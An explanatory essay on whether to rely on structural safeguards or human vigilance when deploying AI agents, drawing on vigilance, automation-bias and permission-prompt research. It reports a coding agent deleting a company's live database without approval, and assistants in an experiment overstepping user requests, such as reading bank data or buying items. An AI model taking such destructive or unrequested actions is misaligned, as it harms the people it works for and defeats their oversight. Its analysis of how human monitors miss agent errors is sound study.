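# Trusting structural safeguards or human vigilance when deploying autonomous AI

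## Two grounds for letting an AI system act on its own

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and carries out the steps itself, using tools such as files, programs and websites. It can log in to a company's database and change it, whereas a chatbot might only answer questions about it. Anyone who lets an agent work alone therefore needs grounds for expecting that its worst mistakes will be stopped. Those grounds can be a person who watches the agent, or structural safeguards that limit and check it whether or not anyone is paying attention. People in aviation and nuclear power have long faced this choice, and ordinary businesses that use agents now face it too.

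Suppose an agent repairing a fault in a company's software is about to run a command that would delete the customer database. If the company relies on a person to prevent this, the agent pauses and shows a permission prompt, a request for approval before it acts. An employee sees "delete" beside the name of the live database and refuses. The company could instead rely on a structural safeguard by giving the agent an account without the right to delete. The database would then reject the command even if no employee was watching.

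In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, faced this situation with neither protection in place. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the company's database during a routine task to "fix" a problem. Nobody had approved the deletion, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that the founder, Jer Crane, was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing.

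Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model's own conduct. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that a single call to the programming interface of Railway, the firm's cloud host, could erase a storage volume without confirmation. The backups sat on the same volume, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from the test environment into the live one. A customer who has lost data has reasons to blame the supplier, but Railway's own response supports the same view. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that a deletion made from the dashboard, the screen that human customers use, takes effect after 48 hours and can be undone until then. The programming interface, through which agents tend to work, had no such delay. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that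 Railway has since added one and recovered PocketOS's data.

### Safeguards, watchers and overseers

A structural safeguard limits, checks or reverses an AI system's actions without depending on one person's attention at that moment. The simplest kind is a hard limit, which makes an action impossible, for example by giving an account no permission to delete data. A hard limit applies to every case, so it also blocks deletions the company wants. An automated reviewer is a second program or model that evaluates each action and allows or blocks it. It could let the agent delete a scratch copy but not the live data, though it would sometimes allow or block the wrong action.

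Institutional checks, such as a regular audit of the agent's logs, are structural too. People carry them out, but a nine-second lapse in one person's attention does not make an audit fail. Railway's 48-hour delay is a mixed case because someone still has to notice the loss. No watcher could react in time without the delay, but most companies can notice a loss within two days.

Human vigilance is a person's sustained attention to a system in order to notice and stop its errors. Permission prompts count as vigilance even though software creates the pause, because the pause prevents errors only if the person reads and understands the request. A human in the loop must approve each decision, while a human on the loop, as Crane was, monitors the system and can step in. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of agents in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that an overseer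 needs four things: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sight of what it is doing, real control over it, and finally the ability to step in, which does not help someone who cannot tell when it is needed.

A person's place in the workflow is thus a poor guide to whether they can change the result. The legal scholar Johann Laux sorts overseers by their influence instead. First-degree overseers can change a decision while it is still open, like a doctor who weighs an AI system's diagnosis before choosing a treatment. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors, correct a decision afterwards. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals about Facebook posts, did this in 2022 when it restored a post that Meta's partly automated system had removed. If a payment system rejects every transaction above a certain fraud score, people can intervene only earlier, when they set the cutoff, or later,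 when a customer complains.

For an agent with access to a database, Laux's distinction between first-degree and second-degree oversight depends on whether the company can undo the agent's actions. If a deletion is irreversible, second-degree oversight can assign blame but cannot restore the data. Crane was in the position of a first-degree overseer, but nine seconds was too little time for him to influence the outcome, and the help came from the people who recovered the files.

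Oversight involves more than vigilance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight and compliance oversight. In systemic oversight, developers follow a system over many tasks and redesign or retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Vigilance matters most in real-time oversight, where someone must catch an error before it does harm.

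### What it means to trust a structure

People speak of trusting a colleague to watch an agent and of trusting a permission system to contain it, but philosophers disagree about whether "trust" can mean the same thing in both cases. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance. We rely on people when we count on their habits, fears or interests, but trusting them means counting on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. Baier writes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." Her example, which is closer to a structural safeguard, is a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers may have to go on buying there, and they count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

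Baier also noticed that trusting someone with something valuable means giving them discretion over how to look after it, within limits that both people usually understand. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even with a kind motive, because the parents didn't hand over that decision. Passi and Singh similarly point out that users of AI agents delegate the choice of procedure along with the work. The PocketOS agent overstepped in much the same way as the babysitter, and this judgment doesn't require attributing good or ill will to it.

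On Baier's account, people can rely on a permission setting but can never trust it. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, also reserved trust for things with wills, though she included firms and government bodies. On her view, a customer could trust Railway but only rely on its 48-hour delay. Human watchers do not fit Baier's account perfectly either. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any good will, and it seems people could trust in the same way an employee whose job is to approve an agent's actions.

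Other philosophers reject the restriction to persons. Jonathan Tallant argues that people really do trust a ladder to hold their weight, and Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, treats trust as a basic stance that people take towards objects and surroundings as well as each other. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives the most useful account here. For Nguyen, to trust something to do a job is to have stopped asking whether it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept at once that the thing will perform with a further disposition to deflect doubts about that acceptance, though strong enough evidence can still overcome it. Nguyen illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with a car accident. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their intentions, but he could no longer put their reliability out of his mind.

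Nguyen thinks limited minds need this attitude because it makes them more efficient by removing checks. Removing checks also leaves people vulnerable, and he calls those who adopt the attitude too readily towards new technology gullible.

Nguyen's account of trust applies differently to the two grounds. A company can trust a hard limit in Nguyen's sense without losing protection, because the limit works just as well after everyone has forgotten about it, as long as it stays in place. Vigilance is the opposite attitude, a readiness to question the agent at each step, so a watcher who comes to trust the agent has stopped doing the job. Passi and Singh observe that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones for this reason. Psychologists have studied a related tendency, automation bias, in which people follow an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves.

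None of this shows that a given structure deserves such trust. Nguyen's example of a memory researcher suggests how a company might justify it. The researcher questions human memory in general, including her own, but still acts on what she remembers about breakfast. Similarly, engineers can attack a permission system every month and rely on it without question in between. They need to test the particular safeguard in its present state, just as a climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what that rope has been through, not just that its maker meant well. In April 2026, for example, deletions on Railway were reversible through the dashboard but not through the route an agent would take. Software also changes without its users knowing, so last year's test may not apply to the current system.

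Whether people can trust a safeguard also depends on whose interests it serves. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system to score people's risk of illness and raises their premiums accordingly. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer could reasonably distrust it because the insurer gains by overestimating risk. Likewise, a safeguard may satisfy the company that deploys an agent but do little to reassure the people whose records the agent handles.

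### The person approach and the system approach

Safety researchers had a similar dispute before AI agents existed. In *Human error*, a *BMJ* article, the psychologist James Reason (2000) contrasted two ways of explaining accidents. The person approach attributes them to the forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness of the nurse, pilot or operator nearest the harm. Its adherents try to change that person's behaviour through posters, retraining, more written procedures or discipline. The system approach assumes that people will err even in the best organisations, so its adherents build defences and, after an accident, ask how and why those defences failed.

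Reason favoured the system approach. He argued that similar circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, often the best ones, and that blaming individuals hides this, though it is satisfying and legally convenient. He cited a finding from aviation maintenance that about 90 per cent of quality lapses were blameless. That figure is evidence against punishment as a remedy, but it does not measure how many errors an engineered barrier would have stopped.

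He pictured defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. Harm gets through only when the holes in many slices line up. The holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people at the scene, and from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers have left in the system, sometimes for years. In the PocketOS case, the agent's delete command corresponds to the active failure. The broad tokens, the shared volume and the missing delay were latent conditions that someone could have found and fixed beforehand.

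The parallel is limited because Reason wrote about people whose own mistakes cause the harm, whereas with an agent the software makes the mistake and the person is there to catch it. The person approach still applies, as the advice that users should read their prompts more carefully. The system approach relies on people as well as machinery, and Reason counted surgeons, pilots and control room operators among the defensive layers. He also admired high reliability organisations, such as nuclear aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which have few accidents despite dangerous work and treat people's ability to adjust to changing events as one of their most important safeguards. Researchers had picked these organisations for their success, so the examples show that human adjustment and safety can coexist, but not how much of the safety that adjustment produced.

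### Three claims that need separating

Arguments for structural safeguards tend to slide between three claims, which call for different evidence.

One ground is that structural safeguards catch more errors than human overseers do. Experiments can test this for a particular safeguard and task by comparing the rates at which each catches errors. After the deletion, Crane and Railway both lean towards structural safeguards. Gaube and colleagues don't compare the two, but they stress that oversight fails easily because overseers miss wrong outputs and sometimes introduce their own errors and biases.

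Another claim is that structures are the better basis for a decision to deploy, because a company can know in advance what they will do. An engineer can try to delete the database with the agent's credentials and learn whether the agent could delete it later in the week, provided nobody changes the permissions. No such test shows how closely an employee will read the fortieth prompt. A company might prefer the structure for that reason even if the employee caught slightly more errors on average, or it might prefer the employee because it wants someone who can answer for the decision. OpenAI relied on the user when it launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025 with the assurance "you're always in control". Passi and Singh, who quote that line, want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the burden.

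The boldest claim, that companies can drop human monitoring altogether, does not follow from the other two. Suppose an automated reviewer stops 90 of every 100 destructive commands, and a person reviewing commands at a prompt stops only 50. If their misses are independent, the two together let 5 through. Removing the person, though much the weaker safeguard, would double that number to 10.

Few people defend dropping human oversight entirely. Passi and Singh hold that agents will always need it, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems because technical safeguards leave some risks in place. The pressure to reduce oversight is mainly commercial. Companies sell agents on how little friction they cause, and, as Passi and Singh acknowledge, an agent loses much of its value if its user must review every action. Oversight can therefore decline in a company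 that never decided to give it up.

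## How watchers miss errors: fading attention and automation bias

A human reviewer can provide much less protection from an AI agent's errors than the company deploying it expects. Nearly all of the agent's actions are harmless, the reviewer may have to watch all day, and the agent's good record gives little reason to expect a mistake in the next minute. Psychologists began studying this kind of work during the Second World War and have since found several ways it leads people to miss errors.

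### The clock test

British airmen patrolling over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that marked German submarines. They had long training and obvious reasons to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Mackworth, who published his first results in 1948, replaced the radar screen with a simpler display. A pointer moved round a plain dial in small steps, about one a second, and made a double step roughly twelve times in each half hour. Participants watched for two hours and pressed a button whenever they noticed a double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's *Workload Transition* (1993), their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent over the first half hour and then more slowly until the end. Psychologists call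 this decline the vigilance decrement. Later experimenters found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes.

Even fresh watchers miss many signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce results from three laboratories in which about 30 signals appeared each hour. Watchers in one laboratory detected roughly 85 per cent of the signals at first and 75 per cent at the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70 per cent to slightly above 50.

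Lack of effort does not explain the decline very well. Mackworth found that urging people to be more attentive made no difference, whereas a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments in which rats and jumping spiders showed a similar decline, which is hard to attribute to a poor attitude to work. These findings count against what Reason called the person approach, which would blame a missed deletion on the reviewer's carelessness.

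It is less certain how far these results apply to someone reviewing an agent, because judging a command is harder than noticing a pointer jump. Watchers do worse, and tend to decline more steeply, when harmless events go by faster, so a busy agent may be harder to monitor. The effects of complexity are mixed. In one well-known experiment, people who monitored three displays at once began to decline from the first signal. Yet Adams and colleagues found that people monitoring 6 to 36 sources missed signals throughout but declined little or not at all over several hours. Mackworth's 10 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for any particular reviewer.

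### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A watcher can miss a signal because it looks like everything else, or because it looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to report. Psychologists separate these causes with signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets put forward in 1954.

Suppose every command an agent proposes gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Dangerous commands give a stronger impression on average, but a harmless clean-up of temporary files can look alarming, and a command that deletes customer records can look routine. Sensitivity is the reviewer's ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Researchers measure it as d′, the difference between the average impressions the two kinds give, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread around each average). The threshold, or criterion, is how strong an impression must be before the reviewer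 objects. Lowering it catches more dangerous commands but also stops more harmless ones.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people on a long watch become worse at telling signals from noise (a loss of sensitivity) or need stronger evidence before they report a signal (a stricter threshold). That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that only the threshold changes, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. In 1977, John Swets reported that the threshold consistently became stricter, while sensitivity fell in only some experiments, by about 20 per cent when it did. In 1995, See and colleagues reviewed 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity had declined in the great majority.

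Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these declines could be measurement artefacts. If watchers hardly ever raise false alarms, a stricter threshold has no false alarms left to remove and can only reduce correct detections. The standard formulas then show a loss of sensitivity that never happened. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens but think it would be a mistake to dismiss every such loss. Some recent analyses also point to lapses, periods in which the watcher responds to nothing, perhaps because of daydreaming.

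The stricter threshold has the firmest support of these effects. It is also the one that rare dangers make worse.

### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A reviewer catches 80 per cent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. The reviewer therefore flags 8 dangerous actions and about 500 of the 9,990 safe ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flags are correct.

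A reviewer who raises a false alarm sees the consequences immediately. The agent stops, a colleague has to explain that the command was fine, and the work runs late. A missed danger may not come to light for weeks, and the reviewer may never hear about it. Reviewers therefore learn to object less often, even if nobody in the company wants that.

Craig proposed in the 1970s that something similar causes much of the vigilance decrement. Watchers, in Craig's view, start out expecting too many signals, then adjust until they report about as many as actually occur. Craig's analysis of 30 published studies supported the idea. The table applies it to the reviewer, whose ability to tell dangerous actions from safe ones stays the same (a d′ of about 2.5). The figures are averages from the standard version of signal detection theory, which assumes bell-shaped distributions of equal spread.

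| Safe actions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Dangerous actions caught, out of 10 | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 5.6 | 5% |
| 0.075% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25% |

In the last row, the reviewer objects only ten times, which is also the number of real dangers, but lets seven or eight of those dangers through. Colleagues might well think the reviewer has improved, because a quarter of the objections are now right and the interruptions have almost stopped.

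Objecting so rarely could still leave the company worse off. At the original threshold, the reviewer raises about 63 objections for every danger caught. If each takes ten minutes to settle, one catch takes about ten and a half hours of work, which is small compared with the harm from an outage like the one at PocketOS. But the reviewer and the people waiting for the agent have to deal with the objections every day, and the benefit is a disaster that does not happen. Programmers who approve a coding agent's requests one after another face the same pressure, and the result is usually called approval fatigue.

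### When the machine is usually right

Mackworth's participants watched a raw display, whereas someone reviewing an agent sees an action that a usually competent system has already chosen. That choice is some evidence that the action is fine, and reviewers can reasonably give it weight, but they risk no longer looking for any other evidence.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on two forms of this problem in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and it appears when people have other tasks competing for their attention. Automation bias appears when a system gives advice or warnings, and it can persist even when other evidence contradicts them. It leads people to make omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or commission errors, where they do something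 wrong because the system advised it.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training does not get rid of them.

The conditions for complacency are common in work with agents, since people use agents largely to free themselves for other things. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's accuracy and foreseeing the consequences of its steps.

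In the classic experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) gave students a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The gauges were always correct and stayed in view.

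When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59 per cent of the time, while students working without an aid responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. These rates cover only the rare moments when the aid failed, so they don't show whether it was useful overall. They show that people may not use correct information even when it is in front of them, but the participants were students in a simple simulation with no lives at stake.

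Professionals have shown similar effects. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer detection tool. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. A tool can therefore worsen the performance of the people a hospital would choose as overseers, though a result from six readers calls for some caution.

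Randomised trials have begun to test doctors with AI systems that give advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan were given six written cases and diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

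The comparison group in that trial also had AI advice, so the result measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice, not with no advice. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to manage written cases with or without ordinary, unsabotaged help from GPT-4. The doctors who had it scored about 6.5 points higher. This is consistent with the earlier trial, because doctors can gain from a system on most cases and still follow it into error on the others. A hospital that looks only at average scores could miss those errors completely. The earlier trial also planted errors in half of the cases, which made bad advice far more common than it would be with a good system. More frequent errors do more damage in total, but they also give doctors more chances to become suspicious.

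### Following an agent without noticing

The researchers knew the right answer in all of these experiments. Much expert work involves choices with several reasonable answers, and people tend to assume that the expert still makes those choices when an agent does the rest. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) introduces a randomised trial that tested this assumption. For the trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each analysed data about a fictional farming cooperative with a coding agent's help, then advised the cooperative whether to expand or discontinue an advisory programme for farmers.

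*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the four decisions in the analysis. The analysts had to choose, for example, whether to measure a farm's yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each decision, the researchers tossed a virtual coin to choose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. They gave the agent hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying anything, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

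The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

These figures could mean that the agent overrode people's opinions, or that it supplied opinions where they had none. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, suggests that both happened. In 77 per cent of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time.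 KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal in a discussion influences everything after it.

Anchoring also happens without machines, and people are bad at recognising it in themselves. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the estate agents' valuations as much as they swayed undergraduates'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the estate agents denied it and credited their own judgement of the property. A company that asks its reviewers whether an AI agent influenced them may get answers that are just as sincere and unreliable.

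The trial's limits make 86 per cent a bad figure to quote for experts in general. The hidden instructions made the agent argue for one side more consistently than it might have otherwise. All the analysts worked on a single task with synthetic data, and they knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

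The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. The agent's assigned preference between expanding and discontinuing the programme shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The four earlier decisions may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on those decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. If someone approves only the conclusion of such an analysis, most of the agent's influence may already have taken effect by then.

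Using the agent also had a large benefit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Despite the 86 per cent figure, these analysts would have worked more slowly and produced much worse statistics without the agent.

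Automation bias in the strict sense involves following a system against contrary evidence. Both options here were defensible, so the trial provides little evidence of how often an expert would follow an agent into a plain mistake. It does bear on whether the expert's approval is a separate check. A second opinion adds most when its errors are unrelated to the first's, and an expert who adopts the agent's assumptions will tend to share its mistakes. Different experts may also share those mistakes with each other. Without instructions, the agent picked the same combination of five options in 91 per cent of test runs, so three analysts using the same model could agree simply because it had made the same choices for each of them.

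### Skills that fade without practice

Reviewers also have to know enough to recognise a bad action, and they may lose that knowledge by leaving the work to the machine. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can of a job and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when the automation fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and an operator who mostly watches gets little practice. The operator is also likely to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than the old job did.

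Bainbridge also noticed that operators of the first automated plants had learned the work by hand, and their successors would not have that experience. She argued that if a company uses a computer because it decides faster or considers more information than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. She cited Mackworth's work as a reason to doubt that even a well-motivated person could watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening.

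Researchers have since measured something like the loss she predicted. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the tool, 795 from the months before its introduction and 648 from the months after. The share of these examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

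If the tool caused that fall, it matters for oversight as well as for days when the tool is out of order, because a doctor needs the same skill to notice a growth that the tool has missed. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool, so changes in the patients or the workload over the same months could account for part of the difference. It also cannot distinguish lost skill from a change of habit, such as looking less carefully after getting used to having help, which a doctor could perhaps reverse quickly.

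Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They cite research on experienced software developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often right, but they leave developers with less and less direct knowledge of the code, and developers need that knowledge to notice when an agent has departed from its plan. People who learn a job with an agent from the beginning may never acquire it.

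The same position paper describes how weak oversight could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's reactions to train the next version of a model. If tired users approve actions they have not really examined, developers may train the next model to produce more actions of the same kind. This seems plausible, but the paper argues for the effect without measuring it, and much of its evidence on fading skills comes from older forms of automation and from users' self-reports.

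### When people reject good advice

A good deal of evidence also suggests that people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model perform, and therefore seen it make mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. This may seem to conflict with the concern that reviewers will defer to an agent.

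These findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the errors, whereas a reviewer who misses an agent's errors has no reason to lose faith in it. A company's reviewers might well defer to a reliable agent for long periods, then reject everything for a while after a public failure. Such general suspicion is not much of a safeguard either. A reviewer who objects to twice as many actions without getting better at telling safe ones from dangerous ones has only lowered the threshold for objecting, and will raise many extra false alarms for each additional dangerous action caught.

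In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglect of automation that would have helped. They traced disuse largely to frequent false alarms, which often occurred because designers had not considered how rare the dangerous condition was. The example of the 10,000 actions therefore applies to automated warnings as well as to human monitoring. If software flags 508 actions and only 8 are dangerous, the employee who receives the warnings will soon learn to dismiss them.

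People can even underweight a machine's advice while it is in front of them. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists on average gave an AI system's predictions too little weight relative to their own reading of the scan. This conflicts with any claim that professionals simply do what the machine says. It may matter that the radiologists received a probability and had their own reading to compare it with, while the analysts in Anthropic's trial received a worked-out argument, often before they had formed a view.

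Researchers still disagree about the size of automation bias, partly because they disagree about what to count as an error. Following bad advice is an error only if the person could have known better, and bad advice is much easier to recognize in some tasks than in others. Experimenters also plant errors more often than a good system makes them, because a trial with one error in a thousand cases would need an enormous number of participants. Vigilance researchers need watchers who raise plenty of false alarms to measure sensitivity properly, and Klein and Feltmate warn that tasks designed to produce those false alarms can end up quite unlike the jobs that prompted the research.

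Most of the evidence still suggests that people miss errors during a long watch over an agent that is nearly always right, which is the case that matters most here. We therefore can't assume that a reviewer who can recognise a dangerous command when asked about it will also catch one during routine monitoring. But we can't predict from this evidence whether a particular reviewer would catch eight in ten dangerous commands or only three in ten.

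## What happens when people approve an agent's actions one by one

A coding agent that asks before each command can require its user to make dozens or hundreds of small security decisions a day. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of how well people and an automated reviewer make these decisions. The people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while the reviewer stopped about nine in ten.

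Anthropic ran the comparison to support its decision to make "auto mode" the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on most plans. Until then, Claude Code had by default asked the user for approval before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, an automated reviewer checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user.

### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic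 also tested the automated reviewer on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent) and the reviewer blocked 937 (89 per cent). Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like approval fatigue, though some of it could arise because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than testers who read. But fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have been in the habit of clicking "approve" at work, or they may not have understood the command. On these figures, a company that gave its reviewers regular breaks could expect to get them back to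 17 per cent at best.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they judged commands poorly or were reluctant to reject them. In ordinary use, people reject 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, they were only four or five times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a harmless one.

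### What the person added

A company could use the person and the reviewer together. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
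| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the reviewer alone. Removing the person would raise the number that got through from 110 to 116, a much smaller increase than the doubling in the earlier invented example.

The testers added so little partly because they caught few commands of any kind. They also tended to miss the same commands as the reviewer. If their misses had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught 13.6 per cent of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, or about 16, but they caught 6. If each command was different, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The evidence would be weaker if the testers saw a small set of commands repeatedly, and Anthropic did not report how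 many different commands it used. The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models.

Those six extra catches amount to one for every 175 dangerous commands. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, as in the earlier example of 10,000 actions, someone would have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each extra catch. At five seconds a prompt, that would take more than 240 hours. It would take much less time if the company asked for approval only for the few kinds of command that could destroy a customer database.

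This was one experiment, with testers who saw every prompt and had no stake in the project. It can't show what a reviewer would add if they knew the system well, or if they saw only the actions a model had flagged as doubtful.

### When a model chooses what people see

An independent experiment tested that last arrangement. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The user's requests called for 11 of the assistant's 18 proposed actions. The other 7 went beyond those requests, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

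People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person for approval. This group blocked 53.9 per cent, so filtering the prompts did not make people noticeably better at refusing the ones that remained.

If the model had blocked those ten actions instead of asking about them, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but also three of the eleven actions that the user needed. Participants let nearly all the needed actions through, but they also approved 46 per cent of the overreach. Some of this overreach may have been welcome. Most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight, which counted as overreach because nobody had requested it.

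Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because their prompts described each action in plain language and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session, and people are worse at detecting rare signals. But the experiments also used different people and different kinds of mistake, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

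A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved two-thirds of the overreach the assistant asked about, and blocked only about 40 per cent of overreach overall. An "ask" rule is less cautious than it seems, because it only postpones the decision until the prompt appears.

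### How people handle prompts at work

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the figure alone is weak evidence. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any script in a language such as Python, and in practice such a script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. For these users, automated review replaces very little human checking.

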